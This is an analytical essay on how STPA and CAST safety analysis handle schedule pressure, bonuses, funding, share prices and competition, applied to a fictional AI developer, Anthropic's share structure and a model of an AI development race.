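In such cases the analyst has to rely on the prompts for explaining a person's decision. Leveson and Thomas name training, procedures and past experience, but not pressure, rewards or culture, and they add that the specific reasons for a flawed control algorithm may depend on the application. An experienced analyst will probably think of pressure anyway, but the analysis then depends on the analyst's experience, which is what "allowed" describes.

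Where a scenario may stop also matters. Leveson and Thomas give a draft scenario in which an aircraft's brake computer never receives the signal that the plane has landed, and they mark it as unfinished because it doesn't explain why the signal is missing. They have no equivalent rule for human decisions. In one of their examples, a flight crew fails to power off a faulty brake computer because the operating procedures did not tell them to. The scenario ends there, and the analyst doesn't have to explain why the procedures left out that instruction.

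The scenario about the release committee's working rule is also complete by this standard. An analyst who stops there leaves out the investors, the rival and the staff's habits, but the *Handbook* does not require them.

Thomas's newer version of the fourth step narrows the gap by requiring the analyst to ask why a well-informed committee would still approve release. The investors are one of many possible answers, and the analyst is not required to consider them.

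Leveson and Thomas have already shown how to close the rest of the gap for a different kind of cause, the hacker. A hacker has no authority over anyone in the company and does not appear in the control structure. To include security in an STPA, the analyst therefore asks, at four points in the fourth step, whether an adversary could have introduced the flaw in the control algorithm, faked or blocked the feedback, interfered with the command on its way to the process, or interfered with the process itself. The analyst can then consider attackers without drawing an arrow for them.

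The *Handbook* contains no similar question about pressure, though other researchers have since proposed guidewords for human and organizational factors. Analysts could ask what each controller, and each person who supplies feedback, stands to lose by acting safely. But they might answer "time pressure" for every control action, and would then be listing single factors again instead of writing scenarios. The same could happen with the questions about attackers, which Leveson and Thomas evidently still thought were worth asking.

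### The procedure for organizations

The *Handbook* also has a chapter on organizations, by Leveson, that gives much more prominence to pressure, rewards and culture. Its procedure starts with interviews rather than the control structure. The analyst asks managers, engineers and, if possible, customers what is going wrong, promising them anonymity and giving them considerable freedom to steer the conversation.

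Leveson's example is a generic company, because what analysts learned at real companies is confidential. The company wants to deliver complex products on time, within budget and to its customers' satisfaction. Staff complain that unrealistic bids put projects behind schedule from the start, and that project managers skip review milestones to catch up. Management rewards the heroics that rescue late projects. Managers answer for cost and schedule but hardly at all for getting a product right the first time, and employees are afraid to take risks because they are often punished for failure.

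Next, the analyst asks what would have to change in the company's culture. Typical answers are that schedule should matter less and that managers should stop punishing people who report bad news. The analyst then restates the answers as principles. The example has nine, including that people make better technical decisions when those decisions are independent of decisions about running the programme.

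The principles then become requirements. An independent authority, not the project manager, must decide whether a project has passed a milestone, and the company must reward project managers for first-time quality. Leveson adds in a note that bonuses for meeting deadlines can lower quality.

The analyst models the control structure only after this. People who know the organization check the model, and the analyst traces each requirement to whoever is supposed to meet it. In the example, this shows that the company rewards project managers more for schedule and budget than for quality and safety. The analyst can then redesign the organization, which might mean changing a few responsibilities or setting up a new authority with its own way of resolving conflicts.

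For the AI company, one requirement could be that no funding deadline may shorten testing. The analyst would find nobody with the responsibility and authority to enforce it, since the evaluation team cannot stop a release and no other controller has the task of protecting its ten weeks. The analyst would thus identify a specific weakness and an obvious remedy without showing the investors as controllers on the diagram.

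Money appears in a similar way in a September 2025 report on health software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The report, which MIT lists among its STPA publications, recommends new oversight roles and adequate resources, among other measures.

This procedure is probably the best one in the *Handbook* for indirect influences, but it finds them by a different method from the four-way search. Leveson lists three steps after the modelling: an informal review, tracing requirements, and formal STPA "where useful". An analyst can therefore complete the procedure without writing down any unsafe control actions. Leveson's 2012 book, *Engineering a Safer World*, has a similar order for organizations, with a section on gap analysis before the one on hazard analysis.

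The tracing in the example also reveals less than it seems to, because staff had already complained in the interviews that managers answered for schedule and cost but not for quality. The analyst restated this complaint as a requirement and found that the company did not meet it. This is useful because it turns a grievance into a defect that someone is responsible for.

The result therefore depends on what people are willing and able to say. Anonymity makes people more willing to speak, but it helps less when they don't notice the influence, as may have been the case in the parts of NASA that denied any schedule pressure. The complaints in Leveson's example also cover customers, suppliers and overoptimistic bids but not rival companies, although companies that bid for contracts usually have rivals.

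Leveson describes how formal STPA could help when a company's risk management is poor and nobody knows why. The analyst can work out all the potential causes, and the company could then study which of them apply. Her list includes a culture that emphasizes positivity, and pressure from management to downgrade the risks of important projects. This is closer to a prompt about pressure than anything in the four basic steps, but it is part of an example, and an analyst who does not read the chapter will not see it.

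She also reports that STPA identifies risks much more effectively than the usual brainstorming by experienced employees. She gives no figures, and in any case the comparison would not show whether STPA is also better at identifying risks that arise from pressure or culture.

### How CAST looks for the same causes

CAST, the related method for analyzing past accidents, includes these influences more directly. MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warn students against stopping at operator error and ignoring "systemic and management factors". For each part of the control structure, the analyst must record its responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the flaws in its mental model and, under a separate heading, the reasons in its context for behaving as it did.

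Leveson divides the causes of accidents into three levels. The lowest level is the events themselves, such as an explosion. The middle level is the conditions that directly produced those events, such as a badly designed valve or an operator who missed an alarm. The top level is the systemic factors that explain why those conditions existed, and these factors tend to contribute to many different accidents.

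Leveson illustrates this with a CAST analysis of a chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, where a reactor exploded in 2014 as Shell was restarting it. Dutch inspectors had mostly checked that companies had the right documents, with a few spot checks on whether anyone followed them. They had also let pass some behaviour at the plant that they could have treated as violations. This was partly because the government had limited resources and relied on companies to identify their own shortcomings. Leveson did not need an arrow to show that limited resources weakened the regulator's control. An STPA analyst could record this as a cause in a loss scenario.

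The CAST analyst, by contrast, has an actual inspection regime to explain, but may still lack the evidence to complete the explanation. The accident report gave no reason why Shell had not set up the plant's automatic controls to help operators during a restart, so Leveson could not say whether cost, habit or oversight was responsible.

Leveson's examples of systemic factors are:

- overconfidence and complacency
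- inadequate feedback, reporting and learning from incidents
- inadequate management of change
- production pressure
- flaws in the design process
- poor maintenance procedures
- overreliance on backups and protection systems

None of the four basic steps of STPA has the analyst go through such a list, but they cover parts of it. Inadequate feedback is the best covered. The prompts about change include a control algorithm that was once adequate but no longer is. Overreliance on protection is partly covered, since an analyst may not drop an unsafe control action merely because a safeguard exists, but that rule protects the analysis from overconfidence, not the organization. Complacency can appear as a false belief in someone's process model. Production pressure has no counterpart, even though Leveson names it as a typical reason for accidents.

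Leveson and Thomas do name competitive and financial pressures in the *Handbook*'s chapter on leading indicators, which are warning signs that an assumption behind the safety design no longer holds. They write that these and other pressures may degrade a company's culture and influence the people who make decisions about safety. The AI company could write down its assumption that the evaluation team always gets ten weeks, then check how many weeks the team actually got for each release. A drop to eight and then to six would be a warning whether the pressure came from the investors, the rival or a source nobody had foreseen. However, this method works only for effects that somebody has decided to measure, and it comes after the hazard analysis rather than within it.

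### Schedule pressure in the Future Combat Systems analysis

A recent analysis of Future Combat Systems, a failed US Army programme, gives a practical example of where schedule pressure can go. The programme was supposed to give the Army 18 new systems connected to one another and to its soldiers. The Army conceived it in 1999 and made it a formal programme in 2003. Boeing and SAIC were in charge of integrating the work of more than 500 contractors. The expected cost grew from $92 billion to over $200 billion, and the software from 33.7 million lines of code to 114 million, before the Defense Department ended the programme in 2009.

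Blissett and Paglioni (2026), in *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis for Organizational Management*, used STPA to examine how the programme's organization contributed to this. They drew mainly on a 2012 RAND Corporation history of the programme. They based their standard of good management on the published principles of two companies and recent reforms in the US Navy. They then wrote eight constraints that the programme should have met, linked them to five losses, and drew a control structure that runs from Congress down to the subcontractors and soldiers.

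Their diagram is informative about feedback. For example, the Army's test organization had a formal channel to the program manager, but its reports often arrived late and filtered. STPA is designed to expose this kind of defect.

Schedule pressure is harder to find. It is prominent in the narrative, where Blissett and Paglioni describe unrealistic scheduling, an environment in which progress took priority over transparent reporting, and government auditors who had questioned the schedule as early as 2003. But none of this appears as a control action. Some of it probably motivated two of the constraints, which call for realistic cost estimates and for funding that adapts to uncertainty. Only one of the eight constraints mentions the schedule. It calls for a structure in which experts can make timely decisions, "keeping in mind schedule, integration, and requirements". Experts are thus expected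 to take the schedule into account, but no constraint protects their judgment from schedule pressure.

Blissett and Paglioni write that they evaluated unsafe control actions, but their tables contain only requirements, constraints and losses. They describe most of the failures as constraints that nobody enforced, without specifying who took which action in what context. A fuller analysis could have included an entry such as "the Defense Department approves the start of development while critical technologies are immature", since the auditors reported in 2003 that the technologies were immature. The analyst would then have had to explain the approval, which nothing in the existing analysis requires, and schedule pressure would have been an obvious candidate.

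This is a short conference paper and part of a larger project, so it isn't a fair test of what a thorough STPA could do. It is also retrospective. The researchers cite RAND's history for each of the eight constraints, so they knew about the problems before they began. Their claim that an early STPA could have anticipated the communication problems may be true, but their analysis cannot confirm it.

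The clearest unsafe control action in the paper comes from a later programme for a display that soldiers wear to see more of the battlefield. The Army gave Microsoft a production contract weeks before discovering that the technology was not ready. This fits the four-way search as a control action provided too early. Blissett and Paglioni attribute it to the Army having "got ahead of itself" and suggest that better feedback would have helped, but they don't consider whether anyone was in a hurry to sign the contract.

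## Funding and rewards

Money is the indirect influence that fits STPA best, because somebody has to approve most large payments. Somebody had to sign the Army's contract with Microsoft, for example. A payer also has a goal, can set terms, and often checks what the money achieved, and Leveson and Thomas recognize control by roughly these signs.

Suppose the example company's investors have signed a contract for a further round of funding, which they may release or withhold. They may want a quick launch because they fear the rival will launch first. Suppose also that the chief executive pays each member of the release committee a bonus when a model launches on its planned date. The analyst can examine both payments in the same way as "approve release".

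### Two payments as control actions

Leveson and Thomas have the analyst invert each unsafe control action to write a constraint. The constraints for "release the next funding round" could be as follows.

| Kind | Unsafe control action by the investors | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Do not release the round when the company cannot otherwise pay its evaluation team and a released model is in use [H-1] | Must release enough to keep the team at work while a released model is in use |
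| Provided | Release the round for training only, when the evaluation team is already behind [H-1] | Must not restrict a round to training when the team is behind |
| Wrong time or order | Release the round only after a launch, when the company's cash will run out before testing ends [H-1] | Must release the round before the cash runs out, whether or not a model has launched |
| Wrong duration | Stop monthly payments in week six of testing [H-1] | Must not stop payments during an evaluation |

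The last row applies only if the investors pay in instalments, since a single transfer has no duration.

All four constraints apply to the investors, who are outside the company and may ignore them. The company could negotiate them into the contract, or the board could keep enough cash in reserve to finish any evaluation that has begun. The reserve is more robust because it works whatever the investors do.

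The bonus is inside the company, so the board can enforce constraints on it directly.

| Kind | Unsafe control action by the chief executive | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Does not pay the bonus when the committee has delayed a launch over a dangerous capability [H-1] | Must pay the bonus in full when the committee delays a launch for safety |
| Provided | Pays the bonus when the committee approved the launch before testing ended [H-1] | Must not pay for a launch that the committee approved before testing ended |
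| Wrong time or order | Pays the bonus on launch day, before any incident reports have arrived [H-1] | Must wait for six months of incident reports before paying |
| Wrong duration | Keeps the offer open after the evaluation team has reported a dangerous capability [H-1] | Must suspend the offer as soon as the team reports one |

These constraints are useful, and an analyst who had only written "time pressure" would not have found them. But the entries lead to the hazard indirectly. If the chief executive withholds a bonus because the committee was cautious, the model under review is unaffected, since it is still unreleased. The danger arises at the next release, when the committee's members remember that caution lost them the bonus. Similarly, a bonus paid after a launch cannot have caused the approval, because the committee acted on the promise. An analyst should therefore add "offer a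 launch bonus" to the diagram as a separate control action. If the diagram included only "pay a launch bonus", most of the search would concern a payment made too late to influence the approval.

The size of the bonus is harder to analyze. Leveson and Thomas have the analyst consider whether a command with an adjustable amount could be too large or too small, such as a brake command that brakes too weakly. They often leave the exact limit "TBD" (to be determined), and an engineer can later calculate it from the aircraft's speed and weight. To calculate a limit for a bonus, the analyst would need a theory of how people respond to money, which STPA does not supply.

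### How a reward changes decisions

A launch bonus changes a committee member's control algorithm so that speed counts for more in her decision. Unlike a brake command, which directs the brakes to act, the bonus doesn't require her to do anything, and she breaks no rule by forgoing it.

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) mathematically modeled employers who want several things from one employee but cannot measure all of them equally well. One of their examples is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics of this feared that teachers would give up on curiosity and good writing to drill the basic skills in the tests.

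In their model, the employee chooses how much effort to put into each task, and effort has a personal cost. She keeps adding effort to a task until the cost of a little more equals the reward for a little more. In a simple version for the AI company, an employee divides her effort between speed (t1) and safety (t2). Each extra unit of effort earns her b1 for speed and b2 for safety, and her cost is

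½t1² + ½t2² + g·t1·t2

The number g measures how much the two tasks compete. If g is zero, working harder on speed does not make safety work any more costly to her. If g is between 0 and 1, it does. Setting each reward equal to the cost of a little more effort gives two equations:

b1 = t1 + g·t2

b2 = t2 + g·t1

Their solution is

t1 = (b1 − g·b2) / (1 − g²)

t2 = (b2 − g·b1) / (1 − g²)

These formulas hold as long as neither effort comes out negative. The table gives some results.

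| g | Speed reward b1 | Safety reward b2 | Speed effort t1 | Safety effort t2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

With g = 0.5, raising the speed reward from 1 to 1.5 halves safety effort, from 0.67 to 0.33, although nobody ordered less safety and the safety reward is unchanged. At a speed reward of 2, safety effort falls to zero. When the speed reward is 1.5, the company can restore safety effort to 0.67 by raising the safety reward to 1.25.

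The safety reward can be something other than money, such as professional pride or dread of causing an accident, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without extra pay for it. In this model, staff who care about safety therefore start from a higher level of safety effort, but they still respond to a speed bonus.

The numbers are illustrative, since g = 0.5 is an assumption and not a measurement from any AI company. If g is negative, the tasks help each other, and a speed bonus increases safety effort. Good automated tests might have this effect, because they let engineers release software sooner and more safely. The argument against launch bonuses therefore depends on whether speed and safety compete, as they almost certainly do when the company must complete ten weeks of testing before a launch.

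Holmstrom and Milgrom also showed that if an employer cannot measure one of the tasks at all, it can encourage that task only by paying less for the other. With the cost function above, the best speed bonus falls to zero once an extra unit of safety effort is worth 1/g times as much to the company as an extra unit of speed, or twice as much for g = 0.5.

They reach a stronger result for a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how much care he takes, and the job is worthless without care. If the builder can shift his attention freely between the two, any bonus for punctuality will lead him to focus entirely on the deadline. The homeowner then does best to pay a fixed sum, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk.

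Another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies is to put the tasks that are easiest to measure into one job, with strong incentives, and the rest into another. At the AI company, the product engineers could have a launch bonus while the evaluation team gets a fixed salary. The company cannot split the release committee's work this way, because the committee weighs speed against safety in a single decision, so its members should probably have fixed pay too. This remedy supports Leveson's principle that technical decisions should be independent of decisions about running the programme, though Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument is different.

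### Examining each reward alone

STPA's third step examines control actions one at a time. Suppose the board pays an award for safety work and the chief executive pays the launch bonus, which he has just raised from 1 to 1.5. The analyst finds nothing wrong with the safety award, since the board still pays it in full and on time. For the launch bonus, the analyst adds the constraint that nobody gets it unless testing is complete. The company obeys this constraint, but safety effort still falls by half. The evaluation team has finished its tests, but the engineers responsible for investigating odd results have spent less time on them.

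Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that employers often use constraints in place of rewards when performance is hard to measure. STPA is good at producing such constraints, for example a rule that no model may launch before week ten. This rule prevents people from shortening the ten weeks, but it doesn't ensure that they do good work during that time.

An analyst can describe an imbalance between rewards in STPA's terms. Leveson and Thomas allow the context of an unsafe control action to include earlier actions and the amounts involved, so the analyst could write "the chief executive raises the launch bonus while the board leaves the safety award unchanged [H-1]". STPA allows this entry, but none of its steps requires the analyst to compare one reward with another.

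Leveson and Thomas point out that drawing the diagram can reveal several controllers giving conflicting commands to the same component. But these two rewards do not conflict as commands, because an employee can accept both, and instructions to work quickly and safely all sound reasonable. They conflict only in how she divides her time. BP's many well-meant initiatives had a similar effect on its refinery staff.

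An analyst could close this gap without checking every pair of rewards. For each person on the diagram, the analyst would list everything that person gains or loses through their work and who decides each item, then ask what the person would do less of if any one gain grew. The committee member's list might include the launch bonus, a promotion, the value of her shares and the respect of her colleagues.

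### Payers who get no feedback on safety

STPA does better when the payer lacks information. Suppose the chief executive can observe speed but not safety effort. After he raises the bonus, speed effort doubles, and he reasonably concludes that the bonus works. He may then raise it again, to 2, which reduces safety effort to zero.

This is a standard STPA scenario. The chief executive's process model is wrong because he lacks feedback, and the procedure requires the analyst to look for such errors, including in the investors' process model once they are on the diagram. If the investors see only revenue and launch dates, they might make the funding round conditional on a launch in two months because nobody has told them that testing takes ten weeks. The obvious remedy is to report the state of the evaluation to them before they set the terms.

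But better feedback can tempt the payer to base rewards on it. If the chief executive rewarded the evaluation team for every model without an unresolved problem, he would be paying the team not to find problems. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, employees can put effort into changing a measurement rather than the thing it is supposed to measure. They mention a teacher in South Carolina who in 1989 gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

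The mining industry provides evidence of this problem in safety. *Why miners report or do not report safety relevant information*, an article in the mining trade magazine E&MJ, draws on safety culture assessments at five mining companies by NIOSH, the US government's institute for workplace safety research. Four of the five offered all their miners money or other rewards if nobody reported an injury during a set period, such as a month. Such bonuses can discourage miners from reporting safety concerns. They also put pressure on an injured miner to stay silent, because a report would deprive every colleague of the reward. Management would then receive fewer reports and might conclude that the mine had become safer.

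In STPA, the analyst would find the false reports by asking why feedback might be wrong. To find the cause, the analyst would also have to notice that management bases people's pay on the feedback they supply. A simple check would be to mark every feedback arrow that affects somebody's pay.

### Evidence on bonuses and major accidents

Companies can count injuries every month, but explosions are too rare for that. In *Do incentives work?*, Maslen and Hopkins (2014) note that companies historically left indicators of major accident risk out of their incentive schemes. After BP's disasters, analysts found that the incentives had worked against process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic leaks) and recommended that companies add indicators of major accident risk. In a conference talk, *Paying Bonuses for Safety*, also in 2014, Maslen and Hopkins cited senior executives' incentives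 in the case of Texas City.

The multitask model would predict this pattern, with a measurable reward for output and none for preventing a rare disaster. But the pattern is not an independent test of the model, because the analysts knew about the disasters when they examined the bonuses.

Hopkins and Maslen's book *Risky Rewards* (2015) is the most extensive work on how company bonuses affect safety. It covers how far people respond to financial incentives, what perverse consequences may follow, and how companies can use incentives to direct attention to major hazards. According to Irwin and Colton's *Should health and safety performance be incentivised by a bonus?* (2021), a recruitment firm's blog post, the book is based on a study of 11 large and complex organizations in hazardous environments. Hopkins and Maslen's 2014 article is a qualitative study of managers' motivations. Such research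 can show how managers understand their bonuses, but not how many accidents the bonuses caused or prevented.

Employees may not notice when safety is added to their bonus scheme. *Do rewards affect a company's safety performance?* (Van de Ven, 2015) describes a case study of a company with high-risk activities and performance-related pay. Safety was formally part of the pay scheme, but the staff did not experience it that way. In the model's terms, b2 was formally positive, but employees perceived it as lower, and only their perception affects what they do. An STPA diagram of the scheme would include the safety reward, so an analyst who didn't interview the staff would credit the company with a control that hardly worked.

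SHP Online (2022) reported on a company that reformed bonuses that were tied to safety results. The company still encouraged confidential reporting and gave small immediate awards, from a thank-you to shopping vouchers, for behaviour that reflected its values, including safety. The article warned that other companies may struggle to win support for such a reform because people believe that these bonuses improve safety.

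Together, these cases make it plausible that bonuses can distort reporting and draw attention away from major hazards. They do not establish how large the effect is, and none of them concerns an AI company. An analyst could use them to justify a constraint on launch bonuses, but not a limit on the size of those bonuses.

### Votes and money at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its ownership structure shows how far formal authority can differ from financial influence. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares.

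| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

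The trust is independent, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. The founders' single Class F share outvotes all other shares on most matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites Anthropic's warning that the votes of Class A holders will usually not affect the result.

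A control structure would therefore have arrows to the board from both the trust and the founders, while the public would have almost no control. An analyst should record the circumstances on which some of this authority depends. Lichtenberg reports that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

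The business partners, who include Amazon and Google, have no votes with their Class N shares, but they can withhold funding that they promised on conditions. This fits STPA's definition of a control action much better than a small shareholder's vote does. Public shareholders can't withhold their money because they have already paid. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a post by a share-trading marketplace, puts Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion, including portions that depend on milestones. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that Google had agreed to offer another $20 billion, subject to conditions, and that $10 billion of this remained after Google bought shares in November.

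An analyst who drew only the voting rights would leave out these payments. To judge how the payments affect safety, the analyst would also need to know their conditions. A revenue milestone would act like the speed reward in the multitask model, and a milestone for completed safety tests like the safety reward.

How much Anthropic depends on such payments is uncertain. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the public offering at $131 billion, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it. The company is therefore far from the position of the fictional developer whose money is about to run out. But Mowshowitz also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, more than three times those two sums combined. Its managers already know that it will need a great deal of future revenue or funding.

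Formal authority can also fail when investors and staff oppose it. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned four days later, after what *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes as an unprecedented employee revolt and huge pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left. In an STPA diagram, the board had the control action "dismiss", but employees and investors reversed its result without having any such authority over the board.

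STPA can capture part of this, because the analyst must ask why a control action might not have its effect. "The board dismisses the chief executive, but the staff threaten to leave and the board takes him back" is a valid loss scenario if the dismissal was needed for safety. However, the procedure does not direct the analyst to the investors or the staff in particular. The case also cannot show how much the investors' pressure mattered by itself, because they and the staff acted at the same time and people still dispute what happened.

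Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release at Anthropic would hold if the company missed a revenue target. Keeping the trustees free of financial interests should help, because it removes one reason for them to favour a launch. The founders, who own shares and run the company, still have that reason.

Public shareholders also get little information about safety. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the company covered the risks to investors at length and hardly mentioned the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus on the latter. In STPA terms, this would add missing feedback. However, Leveson and Thomas also count it as a flaw when feedback goes to someone who cannot act on it, and these shareholders cannot order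 a pause, although they can sell their shares, which may lower the price.

### Where a share price would go

Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and on 20 November they closed at $88.91. As Zinner points out, that day's trades were between investors and did not change how much Anthropic had raised. A fall in the price would not reduce that amount either. If the price affects safety, it does so through what people at the company expect and what they own.

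A share price is not a control action, because it results from thousands of people's separate decisions to buy or sell, not from a controller with a goal and authority over the company. Drawing "the market" as a controller would not help much, because nobody can provide or withhold a 10 percent fall. One published STPA model of AI treats capital as a controller, but that is easier to defend for an investor who negotiates terms than for a stock exchange. The price also doesn't belong in the context of an unsafe control action, since a falling price does not make an AI model more dangerous to release.

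The analyst can still record the price as an input to the executives, as part of their beliefs about what investors want, or as a reason their control algorithm favours a launch, but none of these is required.

The effect on the control algorithm could be large. Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, so a one-dollar change in the share price changes the value of each holding by about $240 million. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of that holding, which would leave about $48 million per dollar. In the multitask model, a share price works like a set of rewards that change every day. Owning shares increases the reward for speed if traders respond to launches, and also increases the reward for safety if they expect a serious accident to ruin the company. The reward for speed is probably more reliable, because traders can see a launch on the day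 it happens but may never learn how carefully the company tested the AI model.

Some decisions connected with the share price are control actions that an analyst can examine in the usual way, such as a board's decisions about how many shares to grant its executives and when they may sell them. For the fictional company, one unsafe control action might be "the board lets the chief executive sell shares in the week of a launch, before incident reports have arrived [H-1]", and the constraint would be that he must wait for those reports. This would weaken his reason to hurry a launch for a quick sale, but it would not affect a chief executive who never sells and regards the price as a measure of how well he is doing.

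## Competition between developers

A rival's plans can affect a company's release even though the rival has no formal link to the company, unlike shareholders, who can vote or sell their shares. The example company's rival has announced a launch in March. The company began its ten weeks of testing at the start of February and cannot finish before April, so its release committee is considering approval in week six, to launch at about the same time as the rival.

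The rival has no authority over the committee. It isn't trying to control the company, would probably be pleased if the company launched late, and may never find out that its announcement had any effect. It is therefore not a controller as Leveson and Thomas define one, and their diagram has no natural arrow for its influence. In introductory slides on STPA, Thomas (2024) labels the diagram's vertical axis "Control, Authority", and two competing companies belong at the same height on that axis.

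Accident investigators have seldom named competition as a cause. The reasons for including it in the analysis come mostly from economic theory and from at least one AI company's safety rules, which take rivals' conduct into account.

### Four ways to model a rival

The simplest option is to draw the announcement as an outside input to the release committee. The analyst then asks where the committee gets its news and whether the news is accurate. If an employee heard about the March launch from a friend at the rival, the date may be wrong. But this option treats the rival as something the company cannot affect, and it leaves the rival's reasons for choosing March out of the model.

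The analyst can instead record a belief in the committee's process model that the rival will ship in March. If the rival has privately postponed its launch to May, the committee may approve a partly tested model to keep up with a March launch that will not happen. The remedy is to confirm the date before acting on it. If the belief is true, the analyst has to ask why the committee's control algorithm shortens its own tests in response to another company's launch date. A belief about a rival can also be self-fulfilling. If the rival chose March because it expected the company to launch then, each is hurrying because of the other, and a list of one committee's beliefs would not show this.

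An analyst could also draw the market as a controller above both companies, which gives customers to whoever launches first. The pressure then appears as an arrow in the diagram, and the analyst can check it for the four types of unsafe control action. But any resulting constraint would apply to the market, and nobody can instruct a market to follow it.

The most complete option is to draw both companies' control structures side by side and link them with horizontal arrows for announcements, published test results and staff who change jobs. Only this option shows how each company reacts to the other. It also needs the most information, and the company doing the analysis knows little about how its rival makes decisions. STPA's search for four types of unsafe control action doesn't apply to the horizontal arrows, because none of them is a control action.

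Leveson and Thomas's procedure allows all of these, but requires only the search for false beliefs.

### The market as a controller at Bear Stearns

*Engineering Financial Safety* (Spencer, 2012), an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, draws the market as a controller. It uses CAST to examine the collapse of Bear Stearns, a large American investment bank that nearly became insolvent in March 2008, during the financial crisis.

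A bank has no hazardous physical process, so Spencer treated its balance sheet as the controlled process. A trader can change the balance sheet only by making a deal with an outside party. She concluded that these parties had more direct control over the balance sheet than the bank's own employees, and she drew "The Market" as a controller, which she acknowledged was a major simplification.

In her view, the market was closer to two other parts of a control loop, the actuator and the sensor. It served as the actuator, the part that carries out commands, because the bank needed it to buy, sell and lend. The bank also used it as a sensor, learning what condition it was in from prices and lenders' behaviour. This was dangerous because the people who noticed the bank was in trouble were the same people it needed to borrow from.

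Bear Stearns's final week shows how fast this worked. On 3 March its regulator inspected its liquid reserves and found no significant issues, and a week later the bank still had $18 billion. On 11 March its rival Goldman Sachs refused a routine transaction worth about $5 million, then agreed to it the next day for a higher fee. The media reported the refusal, and that day Bear Stearns paid out $1.1 billion to trading partners who wanted more collateral. On 13 March it told the regulator it would not be able to operate normally the next day.

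The refusal may not have caused the collapse, since a rating agency had downgraded 15 of the bank's mortgage securities on 10 March and investors were already panicking. But it shows a drawback of drawing the market as one box, which treats the refusal as just part of the market's behaviour. Somebody at Goldman Sachs decided to refuse, and an analyst could have examined that decision, including what the person knew and how others would interpret it.

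Competition appears in Spencer's analysis only as background. Under "context", she recorded that all the big firms borrowed heavily and held many mortgage securities, and considered this necessary to compete. She also listed the regulators' false belief that banks would regulate themselves to stay competitive. Neither observation concerns a control action, so her method did not require her to ask who could have changed the terms on which the banks competed.

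She came closer to the problem when discussing bank regulation in general. Regulators had relied largely on rules about how much capital each bank must hold, which assumes that a financial system is safe if every bank in it is safe. Spencer compared this to assuming that a machine is safe if every part is reliable, the engineering mistake that STAMP was meant to correct. She could not identify a single controller at the top of the system and recommended creating one regulator to oversee the whole financial sector.

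Her evidence was limited to media accounts of the bank, and she grouped all its business units together. Because she studied only one bank, she could not trace how the decisions of several competing banks combined. The thesis supports the claim that an analyst can fit a market into a STAMP model more strongly than the claim that doing so reveals much about competition.

An analyst studying the AI company could avoid part of the difficulty by replacing "the market" with specific parties, such as a large customer who promises a contract to whichever developer ships first. This customer has a goal, sets terms and makes a decision, so the analyst can examine "offer the contract" as a control action and propose that the customer make completed safety tests a condition of the contract.

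### A model of a race

Even with every customer on the diagram, the analyst would still need some account of how competition changes a company's choices. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, supplied a simple one. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. It has these parts:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and µ with equal probability.
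- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins and succeeds.

The number e measures the "enmity" between teams, from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

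Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Winning is worth e·s more to it than losing, so it gains d·e·s/µ. But it would have won anyway in one race out of n, and in those races it has added d to the chance of a disaster, which costs it d/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

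s = µ / (e·n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

If two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins almost 60 percent of the time and its expected payoff rises to about 0.54, while the other's falls to just over 0.40. The other team then has a reason to lower its own safety. They reach equilibrium when both are at 0.5. Each still wins half the time, but the chance of a disaster is 50 percent and each team's expected payoff has fallen to 0.25.

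The table gives the chance of a disaster in other cases, all with µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
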